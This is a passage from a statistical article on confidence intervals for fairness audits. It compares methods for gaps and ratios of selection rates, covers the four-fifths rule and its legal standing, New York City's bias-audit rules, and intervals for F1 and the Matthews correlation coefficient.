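| Miettinen–Nurminen | most probable rates for each candidate gap | −0.26 to +0.05 |
| Flat-prior Bayesian | posterior distribution | −0.23 to +0.05 |
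| Mohammed | rates with the largest variance | −0.48 to +0.09 |

All the intervals except Wald's include zero, so the data are compatible with equal treatment, but also with a gap of 20 percentage points or more. The choice of method matters less when the counts are less extreme. In an example from Wang, with selection rates of 12/40 and 80/200, the Wald interval is −0.26 to +0.06 and Newcombe's is −0.24 to +0.07.

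### Exact tests and the unknown common rate

None of these intervals guarantees 95% coverage. A guarantee requires the binomial distribution itself, and a method that uses it must eliminate the unknown rates in some other way. R. A. Fisher's exact test does this by treating all the totals in the table as fixed.

| | Selected | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Large group | 40 | 160 | 200 |
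| Total | 40 | 172 | 212 |

If the tool selects everyone at the same rate r, the probability of this table is C(200, 40) r<sup>40</sup>(1 − r)<sup>172</sup>, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The probability that it selects 40 of the 212 people in total is C(212, 40) r<sup>40</sup>(1 − r)<sup>172</sup>. Dividing the first by the second gives the probability of the table given its totals, and r cancels:

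$$\frac{\binom{200}{40}}{\binom{212}{40}} = 0.075$$

Zero selections is the worst possible result for the small group, so 0.075 is also the one-sided p-value. The usual two-sided p-value is 0.13, because it adds the probabilities of all other outcomes that are no more likely than the observed one, which here are five or more selections in the small group.

George Barnard's test, from 1945, fixes only the sizes of the two groups. The small group can have 0 to 12 selections and the large one 0 to 200, which makes 2,613 possible tables. Modern versions usually rank these tables by the score statistic for a gap of zero, which is −1.72 for the observed table. For a given selection rate r shared by both groups, the test adds up the probabilities of all tables with a statistic of −1.72 or lower. The p-value is the largest such sum over all values of r from zero to one.

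In the hiring example, the largest sum is 0.08, at a common rate of about 0.99. At that rate, a single rejection among the 12 is enough for a low statistic if the large group has at most two rejections. But the tool selected only 40 of 212 applicants, so a rate of 0.99 is implausible, and at plausible rates the sum never exceeds about 0.04. Roger Berger and Dennis Boos proposed searching only a very wide confidence interval for the nuisance rate, for example at a level of 99.99%, and adding the small remaining error probability to the p-value. This lowers the p-value to about 0.04.

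Ivan Chan and Zhongxin Zhang extended the worst-case approach from a test of zero to an interval for the gap:

1. Choose a candidate gap, such as +0.10.
2. Compute the score statistic for that gap in each of the 2,613 tables.
3. Choose a rate for the large group, which also fixes the small group's rate, and add up the probabilities of all tables whose statistic is at or below the observed one.
4. Repeat step 3 for every possible rate and keep the largest sum.
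5. Do the same for tables at or above the observed statistic.
6. Include the candidate gap if both of the largest sums exceed 2.5%.

Coverage is then at least 95%, whatever the two rates are. In the hiring example, the interval includes zero because 0.08 exceeds 0.025, and it would still include zero if the search covered only plausible rates. Alan Agresti and Yongyi Min replaced the last steps with a single two-sided test at 5%, which usually gives a shorter interval with the same guarantee.

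### Whether fixing the totals discards information

Critics of Fisher's test object that the audit did not fix the number of selections. Another sample of 212 applicants might have had 35 or 45. The test considers only tables with exactly 40, which leaves 13 possible results and large gaps between the possible p-values. Even if none of the 12 applicants in the small group were selected, the one-sided p-value would be 0.075, so the test cannot show a disadvantage for that group at the 2.5% level. To reach that level with none of the 12 selected, the large group would need at least 55 selections.

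Suppose each group has three people, and the tool selects everyone in one group and no one in the other. Fisher's one-sided p-value is 1/20. The unconditional p-value is 1/64, reached when the common selection rate is one half. The unconditional value is smaller by a factor of 20/64, which is the probability that the tool selects exactly three of the six people at that rate. Defenders of conditioning reply that this factor reflects how many people were selected overall and has almost nothing to do with a gap between the groups, so it should not make the evidence look stronger. Fisher raised this kind of objection, and Barnard later withdrew the unconditional test.

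A medical trial suggests that the coarse steps matter more than any lost information. Among children in cardiac arrest, 7 of 34 given a standard second dose of epinephrine survived for 24 hours, compared with 1 of 34 given a high second dose. Fagerland and colleagues report a p-value of 0.054 from Fisher's test and 0.028 from an exact unconditional test. The mid-P version of Fisher's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed table, gives 0.030. This nearly matches the unconditional result, even though the mid-P version fixes the same totals as Fisher's test. However, the mid-P version does not guarantee the error rate.

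The unconditional methods are not always stronger, as the hiring example shows, where the worst case of 0.08 is slightly above Fisher's 0.075. They also cost some width. For the survival gap in the trial, Fagerland and colleagues give these intervals:

| Method | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Newcombe | 0.019 to 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Miettinen–Nurminen | 0.028 to 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Agresti–Min | 0.024 to 0.35 | 0.33 |
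| Chan–Zhang | 0.019 to 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Santner–Snell | −0.069 to 0.41 | 0.48 |

Guaranteeing coverage widens the interval only slightly here if the method ranks tables by the score statistic. The Santner–Snell interval is also exact but ranks tables by the raw difference between the observed rates, and it is the only interval here that includes zero. The interval in *A New Exact Confidence Interval for the Difference of Two Binomial Proportions* (Zielinski, 2019) likewise uses only the group sizes and the observed difference. Such a method treats rates of 0 and 0.20 the same as rates of 0.40 and 0.60, although the measured gap varies much less when the rates are near 0 or 1.

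Newcombe's interval is simple enough to compute on a pocket calculator, and Fisher's test needs only one sum. The Chan–Zhang interval requires a sum over the possible tables for every combination of candidate gap and nuisance rate. This is quick for groups of 12 and 200, which have a few thousand possible tables, but two groups of 5,000 have 25 million. Auditors can reserve exact intervals for small groups, where they make the most difference.

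### Fisher's test and the odds ratio

Inverting Fisher's test does not give an interval for the gap. If the true rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> differ, the probability of x selections in the small group, given 40 in total, is proportional to

$$\binom{12}{x}\binom{200}{40-x}\,\theta^x, \qquad \theta = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_2/(1-p_2)}$$

The two rates now appear only through the odds ratio θ, so one can test each value of θ without knowing the rates themselves. The odds of selection are the probability of selection divided by the probability of rejection, and θ is the small group's odds divided by the large group's. In the hiring example, the exact 95% interval for θ runs from 0 to 1.52.

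The same odds ratio can correspond to different gaps, depending on the selection rates. If θ is 1.52, the gap is +0.01 when the large group's selection rate is 0.02, about +0.08 when it is 0.20, and about +0.10 when it is 0.50. Fixing the totals does not remove the nuisance parameter for any gap other than zero, so an interval for the gap with guaranteed coverage requires the unconditional approach.

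Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that the intervals from Fisher's test are far too wide in small samples. A 1969 result by Patricia Altham, which they cite, helps explain why. Fisher's one-sided test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis that starts with one imaginary selection in the small group and one imaginary rejection in the large one, both of which count against finding a disadvantage. With that prior, the posterior probability that the small group has the higher selection rate equals Fisher's p-value of 0.075, compared with 0.058 under flat priors.

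### Coverage in small and unequal groups

Fairness audits typically compare a small group with a much larger one, but many studies of coverage focus on groups of equal size. Agresti and Caffo include a comparison between groups of 30 and 10. They calculated the average coverage of nominal 95% intervals over true rates drawn uniformly between zero and one.

| Method, groups of 30 and 10 | Average coverage | Share of rate pairs with coverage below 93% | Average width |
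|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 89.5% | 93.4% | 0.537 |
| Agresti–Caffo | 95.9% | 0.4% | 0.553 |
| Newcombe | 95.0% | 2.9% | 0.537 |

Newcombe's interval covers the true gap much more often than the Wald interval and is no wider on average. Agresti and Caffo's interval is a little wider, and its coverage rarely falls far below the nominal level. In 10,000 random cases with 10 to 30 people per group, its lowest coverage was 92%, compared with 86% for Newcombe's. Newcombe's coverage was low mainly when one true rate was near zero and the other near one, which is unusual in a fairness audit. Both intervals are too conservative when the true rates are both near zero or both near one.

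When these intervals miss the true difference, they more often overstate it than understate it. On average, Newcombe's interval lay too far from zero in 3.3% of samples, and too close to zero or on the other side of it in 1.4%.

Fagerland and colleagues also found that the Agresti–Caffo, Newcombe and Miettinen–Nurminen intervals performed well with groups of 20 and 10, while unequal sizes lowered the coverage of the Wald interval further. The Chan–Zhang interval could be seriously conservative with groups of 15 and 5, and the Agresti–Min interval less so. Fagerland and colleagues recommend Agresti–Min for groups below 30 and Newcombe for larger ones, and consider the Wald interval acceptable when each group has at least about 100 cases. Mohammed's exact calculations for two groups of 45 also support Newcombe. At rates of 10% in both groups, its coverage was 96.6%, compared with 94.1% for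 Wald and 99.9% for the worst-case method, whose excess coverage does not shrink in larger samples.

These comparisons don't include groups nearly as unequal in size as 12 and 200. For those sizes, when both groups have a selection rate of 20%, the exact coverage of Newcombe's interval is about 96%, compared with 91% for Wald. But Newcombe's interval wrongly shows the small group at a disadvantage in only 0.3% of audits, while it wrongly shows it favoured in 3.7%. At these rates, it shows a disadvantage only when the tool selects none of the 12 and at least 50 of the 200. If the tool selected 20% of the large group and only 5% of the small one, the interval would show the disparity less than 3% of the time. An interval that includes zero is therefore very weak evidence of fairness for such a small group, and the auditor should report how far it extends on each side of zero.

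With large samples, the choice of method seldom changes the conclusion. *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods* recomputed intervals for antibiotic trials designed to show that one treatment is not worse than another by more than a set margin. Of 216 comparisons, 170 met that standard with the Wald interval and 165 with Newcombe's or Miettinen–Nurminen's. The median width was 13.0 percentage points for the Wald interval and 13.6 for the other two.

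In 2011, Fagerland and colleagues listed packages for R, SAS and Stata that computed Newcombe's interval, although Bowyer and colleagues say it is missing from standard software libraries. The more practical danger is that software may default to a poor interval. According to PSI AIMS's *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R*, the R package cardx offers only Wald's interval for the difference between two proportions.

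### Two gaps at once

Equalized odds involves two gaps, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates, each with its own 95% interval. The errors in the two estimated gaps are independent given the numbers of actual positives and negatives, so if each interval has exactly 95% coverage, both contain their true gaps in 0.95², or 90.25%, of audits. An auditor who rejects equalized odds whenever either interval excludes zero would therefore reject it almost 10% of the time when it holds.

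The Bonferroni correction, which Wang recommends for a small set of planned comparisons, divides the permitted 5% error rate among the intervals. With two 97.5% intervals, at least one misses its true gap in at most 5% of audits, because the chance that either misses cannot exceed the sum of the two chances. This holds whether or not the errors are independent, as long as each interval reaches its nominal level. Assuming independence would lower the required level only to √0.95, or 97.47%.

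For the confusion matrices of groups A and B at the beginning, the Newcombe intervals for B minus A are:

| Gap | Measured | Separate 95% interval | 97.5% interval for joint use |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | −0.20 | −0.50 to +0.06 | −0.53 to +0.09 |
| False positive rate | −0.10 | −0.20 to +0.07 | −0.21 to +0.10 |

The last column gives a rectangle of possible pairs of gaps. It includes (0, 0), so the data do not rule out equalized odds. Some audits report only the larger of the two absolute gaps, which is 0.20 here. The same rectangle gives an interval of 0 to 0.53 for this larger gap.

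The auditor can also divide the 5% unevenly. Group B has only 10 actual positives but 30 actual negatives, so allowing an error of 4% for the true positive rate and 1% for the false positive rate would narrow the wider interval and widen the other. The auditor must choose the split before seeing the results. If the audit compares five groups with one reference group on both rates, it has ten gaps, and each needs a 99.5% interval, which is about 43% wider than a 95% interval under the normal approximation. The gaps are not independent because they share a reference group, but the Bonferroni correction still applies.

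No correction is needed to certify that both gaps are small. Suppose the auditor approves a classifier only when both 95% intervals lie within ±0.10. If either true gap is outside that range, the classifier can be approved only when the interval for that gap misses the true value, which happens at most 5% of the time if the interval has its nominal coverage. Requiring the other interval to lie within ±0.10 as well can only make a wrongful approval less likely. Neither interval in the example comes close to meeting this standard, so the audit can neither reject equalized odds nor certify it.

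## Intervals for the ratio of two selection rates and the four-fifths rule

American hiring practice usually compares groups by the ratio of their selection rates, not the difference. The best-known version is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission adopted with three other federal agencies (EEOC, 1978). Under section 4D (29 CFR 1607.4D), enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths, or 80%, of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group. An employer can still justify the procedure by showing that it is job-related.

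Under the same paragraph, a larger difference may not count as adverse impact if it is "based on small numbers" and not statistically significant, while a smaller one may count if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms". If the numbers are "too small to be reliable", the agencies may consider results over a longer period or from similar use elsewhere. The paragraph does not specify a minimum count or a statistical test.

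In 1979 the agencies published questions and answers that included a case where an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, so the ratio is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. The agencies said they would not assume adverse impact from such numbers without other evidence. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black selection rate would have been higher than the white rate.

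### Legal standing in late 2026

The rule is still in the federal code, but the agencies behind it are abandoning the framework it belongs to. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, described the Guidelines as still in effect but unconstitutional, because they make employers liable for unequal outcomes regardless of likely intent. It also found unlawful the requirement that employers validate a procedure with adverse impact by documenting that it predicts or reflects job performance. According to the Justice Department, employers who use aptitude tests and similar tools do not violate Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination, merely because outcomes differ between groups.

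National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) explains that the opinion binds federal agencies, but the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or bind courts. Congress wrote liability for disparate impact into the statute in 1991, so private plaintiffs can still sue.

Other agencies have removed the Guidelines from their own rules. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) rescinded the copy that applied to federal contractors, effective October 26, 2026, but did not change the Guidelines elsewhere. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, issued an interim rule deleting references to them from federal hiring regulations. The EEOC sent its own proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.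 The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, but the National Law Review reported that the agency had not yet issued a final rule. On that timetable, section 4D would remain in the code through December 2026.

The EEOC also applied these principles to hiring software in *Title VII and AI* (2023), a guidance document it removed from its website in January 2025.

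### Impact ratios in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which does not depend on the federal Guidelines, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The city's rules, adopted in 2023, define the impact ratio as a category's selection rate divided by that of the most selected category. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median of the whole sample. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, which can contain very few people.

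An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must then justify the omission and still report the category's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate. The exemption depends on the category's share of the data, not the number of people in it. An auditor may therefore omit a category of 900 people from an audit of 50,000 applicants, even though its selection rate would be fairly precise, but must keep a category of six in an audit of 300.

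The rules do not require a confidence interval or a significance test, and they set no minimum ratio. They allow test data when an employer has too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, but do not define that phrase. Because the summary includes the number of applicants and the selection rate for each category, readers can calculate intervals themselves.

### One more selection

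Suppose a tool selects 3 of 10 applicants from a small group and 40 of 100 from a large reference group. The ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. One more selection from the small group would raise the ratio to 1.00, and no value in between is possible unless the reference group's count changes. If the small group would have fewer than five selections at the reference group's rate, one selection below that number is enough to fail the rule.

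The four-fifths rule compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, which adds a second source of false alarms. If the tool selects 6 of the 10, the small group becomes the reference, and the large group's ratio is 0.40/0.60 = 0.67. A tool with a true selection rate of 40% in both groups would select six or more of the ten in about 17% of audits. The small group would fall below the threshold in about 32% of audits and the large group in about 26%, so the tool would fail the rule in about 58% overall.

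### The interval on the log scale

The ratio of two estimated rates has a skewed distribution. It cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, and underestimating the reference group's rate raises the ratio more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. The spread of the estimate also grows with the true ratio, so an observed ratio of 0.75 is compatible with true ratios further above 0.75 than below it.

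Taking logarithms makes the distribution more symmetric, because halving and doubling a ratio are then changes of equal size. It also turns the ratio into a difference, ln p̂<sub>1</sub> − ln p̂<sub>2</sub>. A small change in p̂ changes ln p̂ by about that amount divided by p, so the variance of ln p̂ is approximately the variance of p̂ divided by p²:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\ln \hat p) \approx \frac{p(1-p)/n}{p^2} = \frac{1-p}{np}$$

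Replacing p with x/n gives 1/x − 1/n. The two groups are independent, so their variances add up:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{x_1}-\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{x_2}-\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

In the example, the standard error of the log ratio is √(1/3 − 1/10 + 1/40 − 1/100), or 0.498. The logarithm of 0.75 is −0.288, so the 95% interval on the log scale is −0.288 ± 0.977. Converted back, the interval for the ratio is 0.28 to 1.99. The data are therefore compatible with the small group's selection rate being anywhere from less than a third of the large group's to almost twice as high.

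The formula fails when nobody in one group is selected, because neither ln 0 nor 1/0 is defined. With ten applicants and a true selection rate of 10%, this happens in 35% of samples. If the tool selects everyone in both groups, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval is the single point 1.

### The unlogged interval of Besse and colleagues

Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, gave machine learning an early large-sample interval for this ratio, which they call disparate impact. They objected that researchers often used fairness measures as scores without any statistical control. Their derivation treats four quantities as jointly normal in large samples, namely each group's share of the data and the shares of the data that are selected members of each group. It then approximates the ratio by a linear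 function of them. The resulting standard error equals the ratio times the SE above, but they apply it without logarithms:

$$\hat R \pm 1.96\,\hat R \times SE$$

Besse and colleagues' examples have several hundred cases or more. In census data on 29,825 people, women are 0.36 times as likely as men to have a high income, with an interval of 0.34 to 0.39. With that many people, taking logarithms makes little difference to the interval. In a German credit dataset, the ratio by national origin is 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule, but the interval of 0.68 to 0.87 includes 0.8. They conclude that the German data do not show discrimination by that standard.

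For selection rates of 3 of 10 and 40 of 100, the unlogged interval for the ratio is 0.02 to 1.48. This interval depends on which group's rate is the numerator. Computing it for the large group's rate divided by the small group's and then inverting the limits gives 0.38 to about 32. The log interval is the same either way.

Fewer selections cause worse problems. With 1 of 10 selected, the unlogged interval is −0.22 to 0.72. The negative lower limit is impossible, and the upper limit is below 0.8, so the interval appears to prove a breach of the four-fifths rule. With none selected, the interval runs from 0 to 0, as the Wald interval for a single rate does.

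### Better intervals for small counts

The score interval, published by P. A. R. Koopman in 1984, works like the Miettinen–Nurminen interval for a gap, but it tests candidate ratios θ, so the most probable rates must satisfy p̃<sub>1</sub> = θp̃<sub>2</sub>:

$$T(\theta) = \frac{\hat p_1 - \theta \hat p_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\tilde p_1(1-\tilde p_1)}{n_1}+\theta^2\,\dfrac{\tilde p_2(1-\tilde p_2)}{n_2}}}$$

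The interval needs no logarithm and works when the small group has no selections. With 3 of 10 selected in the small group and 40 of 100 in the other, it runs from 0.26 to 1.60.

A simpler remedy adds half a selection to each group, so that each rate becomes (x + ½)/(n + ½), and uses the adjusted counts in the SE formula. This removes most of the bias in the estimated logarithm of a rate, but it biases the ratio because the half selection raises a small group's rate much more than a large group's. In the example, the ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.83, enough to pass the four-fifths rule. If the true rates were 20% for the small group and 40% for the large one, the adjusted ratio would average about 0.60 instead of 0.50. An auditor who uses this interval should therefore also report the unadjusted ratio.

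The table gives the intervals for three possible results when the tool selects 40 of 100 in the large group. The last two columns assume that the tool's true selection rate is 40% in both groups.

| Method | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Coverage | Wrongly shows small group disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, unlogged | 0.02 to 1.48 | −0.22 to 0.72 | 0 to 0 | 92% | 6% |
| Log | 0.28 to 1.99 | 0.04 to 1.63 | undefined | 94% | 0% |
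| Log, half selections added | 0.34 to 2.01 | 0.08 to 1.59 | 0.01 to 1.79 | 93% | 0% |
| Koopman | 0.26 to 1.60 | 0.04 to 1.04 | 0 to 0.70 | 95% | 2% |

The log interval's coverage looks acceptable, but when the interval is wrong, it nearly always wrongly shows the small group as favoured. Its upper limit is so high that it does not show a disadvantage even when only one of the group's ten candidates is selected. Adding half a selection to the counts does not help, because the interval still reaches 1.79 when none of the group is selected. Koopman's interval divides its errors more evenly between the two directions and is the best choice here.

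None of these intervals guarantees 95% coverage at every pair of rates, but the exact unconditional method does, for ratios as well as gaps.

### False alarms and misses

Soon after the four-fifths rule was introduced, Greenberg calculated its error rates for two and three groups with a range of true passing rates in *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* (1979). The rule would miss many cases of real discrimination and flag fair procedures a substantial fraction of the time.

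Greenberg also calculated how many applicants each group needs for the expected lowest rate to be at least four-fifths of the expected highest, when up to ten groups have the same true rate. The required number rises with the number of groups, because extreme rates are more likely to occur by chance when there are more groups. By a normal approximation, if the true rate is 20%, two groups need about 100 applicants each, while ten groups need about 770 each. Even with about 100 applicants in each of two groups, a fair procedure would fail the rule about 40% of the time.

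Scott Morris and Russell Lobsenz (2000) proposed a significance test and a confidence interval for the ratio, both based on its logarithm. They found that tests had little power (a low chance of detecting a real disparity) at sample sizes typical of such cases. Philip Roth, Philip Bobko and Fred Switzer (2006) simulated the four-fifths rule and found that it often gave false alarms, but less often when they also required a statistically significant difference. Michael Collins and Morris (2008) compared tests for small samples and found that all had low power. They advised against Fisher's exact test because it was too conservative.

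Exact calculations for groups of 10 and 100 show the size of this trade-off. They use the standard two-sided significance test at the 5% level, which finds a difference whenever Koopman's interval excludes 1.

| True selection rates, small and large group | Outcome | Four-fifths rule | Significance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 40% | wrongly flags a disadvantage for the small group | 32% | 2% |
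| 20% and 40% | fails to flag it | 18% | 79% |

### A fixed threshold or a significance test

The four-fifths rule measures how large a disparity is, and any employer can calculate it. But it ignores sample size, so it treats 3 of 10 against 40 of 100 the same as 3,000 of 10,000 against 40,000 of 100,000. The result also depends on whether one compares selection rates or rejection rates. If a tool selects 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of selection rates is 0.92, well above the 0.8 threshold, although the second group's rejection rate is five times as high.

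A significance test limits false alarms to a known rate. In 1977 the US Supreme Court suggested in two discrimination cases that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make chance an unlikely explanation. According to the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development, the state commission that hears discrimination cases held in 1989 that failing the four-fifths rule creates no presumption of discrimination and that more reliable statistical tests exist.

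Requiring statistical significance disadvantages people in small groups and at small employers, where even a severe disparity is rarely significant. The Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development's *632.3 Adequacy of sample size and statistical evidence* lists a claim, based on two promotion postings, that failed because the numbers were too small. In an age discrimination case, seven years of hiring for a maintenance job were still not enough, and the complainant had no data on applicants' ages.

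Collecting data over a longer period, as the Guidelines suggest, can take too long to help. If the tool selected 3 of 10 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from the other every year for ten years, the log interval for the combined data would be 0.55 to 1.02, which still includes a ratio of 1, meaning equal selection rates. Combining years also assumes that the tool and the applicants stay much the same.

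In very large samples, a significance test has the opposite fault of detecting differences too small to matter much. Selection rates of 38% and 40% differ significantly with 10,000 applicants in each group, though few people would consider the difference serious.

An interval for the ratio answers part of each objection, because its width depends on the sample size and its position shows how large the disparity may be. An auditor can compare it with both 0.8 and 1. These are log intervals:

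| Selected in each group | Ratio | 95% interval | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10, 40 of 100 | 0.75 | 0.28 to 1.99 | compatible with equal rates and with a severe disparity |
| 60 of 200, 80 of 200 | 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.98 | a disparity, possibly smaller than the rule's threshold |
| 200 of 1,000, 400 of 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.43 to 0.58 | a disparity larger than the threshold |
| 3,800 of 10,000, 4,000 of 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.98 | a disparity smaller than the threshold |

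The four-fifths rule gives the same result for the first two rows because their ratios are equal, and a significance test gives the same result for the last three because they all show a significant difference.

An interval that includes both 0.8 and 1 does not determine who should bear the burden of proof. Besse and colleagues' formal test puts the burden on the tool's operator, because it assumes that the ratio is at or below the threshold unless the data show otherwise. But in the German credit example, they conclude that discrimination has not been shown because the interval includes 0.8, which puts the burden on the person complaining. Under their formal test, the same data would also fail to show that the bank's ratio is above the threshold.

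Either burden can be very hard to meet. If the observed rates are 30% and 40% in groups of equal size, the upper limit falls below 0.8 only with about 3,500 applicants in each group. If both observed rates are 40%, the lower limit rises above 0.8 with about 230 in each. Even if the large group's rate were known exactly, the small group would still need 116 applicants, so equal observed rates in a group of ten could not show that the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

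## Multinomial methods for metrics that combine several counts

A selection rate or a true positive rate is the proportion of successes in one set of cases. Other popular metrics, such as F1, the Matthews correlation coefficient and scores that merge several fairness gaps into one number, combine several counts. Binomial intervals do not apply to them directly, so the analyst has to use the multinomial distribution of all the counts or reduce the problem to a binomial one.

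Group B in the running example has 6 true positives, 4 false negatives, 3 false positives and 27 true negatives. Its F1 is 12/19, or 0.63. Only 13 people enter the calculation, but the denominator is 19 because each true positive counts twice. Treating F1 as 12 successes in 19 trials gives a standard error of 0.111, while the correct large-sample value, derived below, is 0.129.

The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four cells:

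$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

For group B it is 150/289, or 0.52. It can be negative, so it cannot be the success rate of a set of trials. Combined fairness scores use even more cells. The equalized odds difference, the larger of the absolute gaps in true and false positive rates, depends on all four cells in each group.

### The delta method

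Each cell's share of the cases is an average of zeros and ones, so the central limit theorem applies to the four shares jointly. A smooth metric is nearly a linear function of the shares over a small enough range. The delta method replaces the metric with this linear approximation and calculates its variance.

The calculation needs the covariance of the cell shares and the gradient of the metric. If π<sub>i</sub> is the probability of cell i, the multinomial distribution gives

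$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\pi_i) = \frac{\pi_i(1-\pi_i)}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\hat\pi_i, \hat\pi_j) = -\frac{\pi_i\pi_j}{N}$$

The gradient consists of the slopes g<sub>i</sub>, which measure how fast the metric changes as each share changes. Together they give

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{metric}) \approx \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_i \pi_i g_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i \pi_i g_i\Big)^2\right]$$

For F1, let d = 2π<sub>TP</sub> + π<sub>FP</sub> + π<sub>FN</sub>. The slope is 2(1 − F1)/d for true positives, −F1/d for each kind of error and zero for true negatives. Group B's observed shares give d = 0.475 and these values:

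| Cell | Share | Slope | Share × slope² |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 0.150 | 1.551 | 0.361 |
| False negatives | 0.100 | −1.330 | 0.177 |
| False positives | 0.075 | −1.330 | 0.133 |
| True negatives | 0.675 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.670. The other sum in the formula is zero, because multiplying every cell by the same factor leaves F1 unchanged. The variance is therefore 0.670/40, the standard error is 0.129, and the 95% interval is 0.38 to 0.89. In terms of the counts, the formula simplifies to

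$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{F_1(1-F_1)(2-F_1)}{2TP+FP+FN}}$$

Without the factor 2 − F1, this would be the standard error of a binomial proportion with 19 trials. The factor corrects for counting each true positive twice.

*Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (Itaya, Tamura and colleagues, 2024) applies the same method to the Matthews coefficient. For group B, the method gives a standard error of 0.159 and an interval of 0.21 to 0.83. The paper also proposes calculating the interval on Fisher's z scale, ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) for a correlation r, and converting the limits back. This brings the skewed distribution of a correlation closer to normal and keeps the limits between −1 and 1. Group B's interval becomes 0.15 to 0.76. *Statistical Inference of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient for Multiclass Classification* (2025) extends these intervals to classifiers with more than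 two classes. In its simulations, coverage fell when samples were small and the classes were unbalanced, and using the z scale could improve it.

### What large-sample theory can and cannot do

The central limit theorem applies directly to the cell shares but not to F1. The delta method carries the result over to F1. Bowyer and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the theorem "cannot be used to construct confidence intervals at all" for metrics that are not simple averages, giving F1 and the odds ratio as examples. Their own appendix uses the delta method to derive the standard error above. The large-sample intervals for the ratio of two selection rates have the same justification. Ferrara and colleagues prove the general result for any metric that is a continuously differentiable function of the cell probabilities.

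The approximation is poor when counts are small. If a classifier makes no errors in the sample, F1 is 1, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, as the Wald interval does when a single observed rate is 0 or 1. A linear approximation to a curved metric is also inaccurate when the shares vary widely from sample to sample.

The delta method also requires the score to be differentiable, and some fairness scores are not differentiable exactly where the classifier is fair. For example, a score defined as the larger absolute gap is zero when equalized odds holds, because both true gaps are zero. The measured score cannot be negative and is above zero in almost every sample, so its distribution never approaches a normal curve centered on zero, however large the sample. The delta method works for this score only when one true gap is clearly larger in absolute value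 than the other and not close to zero.

### A binomial shortcut for F1

F1 is not a binomial proportion, but it is a function of one. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, use the share of true positives among the relevant cases, meaning those that are actually positive or predicted positive:

$$F^* = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2F^*}{1+F^*}$$

Given the number of relevant cases, the number of true positives is binomial with success probability F*. F1 always increases with F*, so an analyst can calculate any binomial interval for F* and convert its two limits into limits for F1, without using the joint distribution of the cells.

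Group B has 6 true positives among 13 relevant cases. The Wilson interval for F* is 0.232 to 0.709, and converting the limits gives 0.38 to 0.83 for F1. Lam and colleagues call this the Wilson indirect method. Their Wilson direct method inverts a score test for F1 itself, which requires solving a fourth-degree equation. The converted Clopper–Pearson interval still has guaranteed coverage of at least 95%, because it contains the true F1 exactly when the original interval contains the true F*.

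| Method | Interval for group B's F1 |
|---|---|
| Delta method | 0.38 to 0.89 |
| Clopper–Pearson, converted | 0.32 to 0.86 |
| Wilson direct | 0.33 to 0.81 |
| Wilson indirect | 0.38 to 0.83 |

Lam and colleagues compared the four methods in 18 simulated conditions with a million samples each. The delta method's coverage was between 90.3% and 92.9% with 25 cases and about 94% with 100. Both Wilson methods stayed between 94.5% and 95.4% at every sample size, while Clopper–Pearson reached 97.6% with 25 cases. The indirect method gave shorter intervals than the direct one when F1 was 0.8 and longer ones when it was 0.32. Small counts are a problem for resampling too. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that when 10% of cases were positive, bootstrap coverage for F1 was often below 95% even with 100 to 300 cases.

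The simulations by Lam and colleagues assumed a prevalence of 50% or 80%, so even their samples of 25 contained about 15 to 24 relevant cases on average. When positives are rare, a much larger sample may contain no more than that, so their recommendations for samples of up to 100 cases are better read as advice about the number of relevant cases. In their example, a language model that detects suggestions in forum posts, only 131 of 833 test cases are relevant. The four intervals are still nearly the same, with lower limits of 0.66 to 0.67 and upper limits of 0.80 to 0.81.

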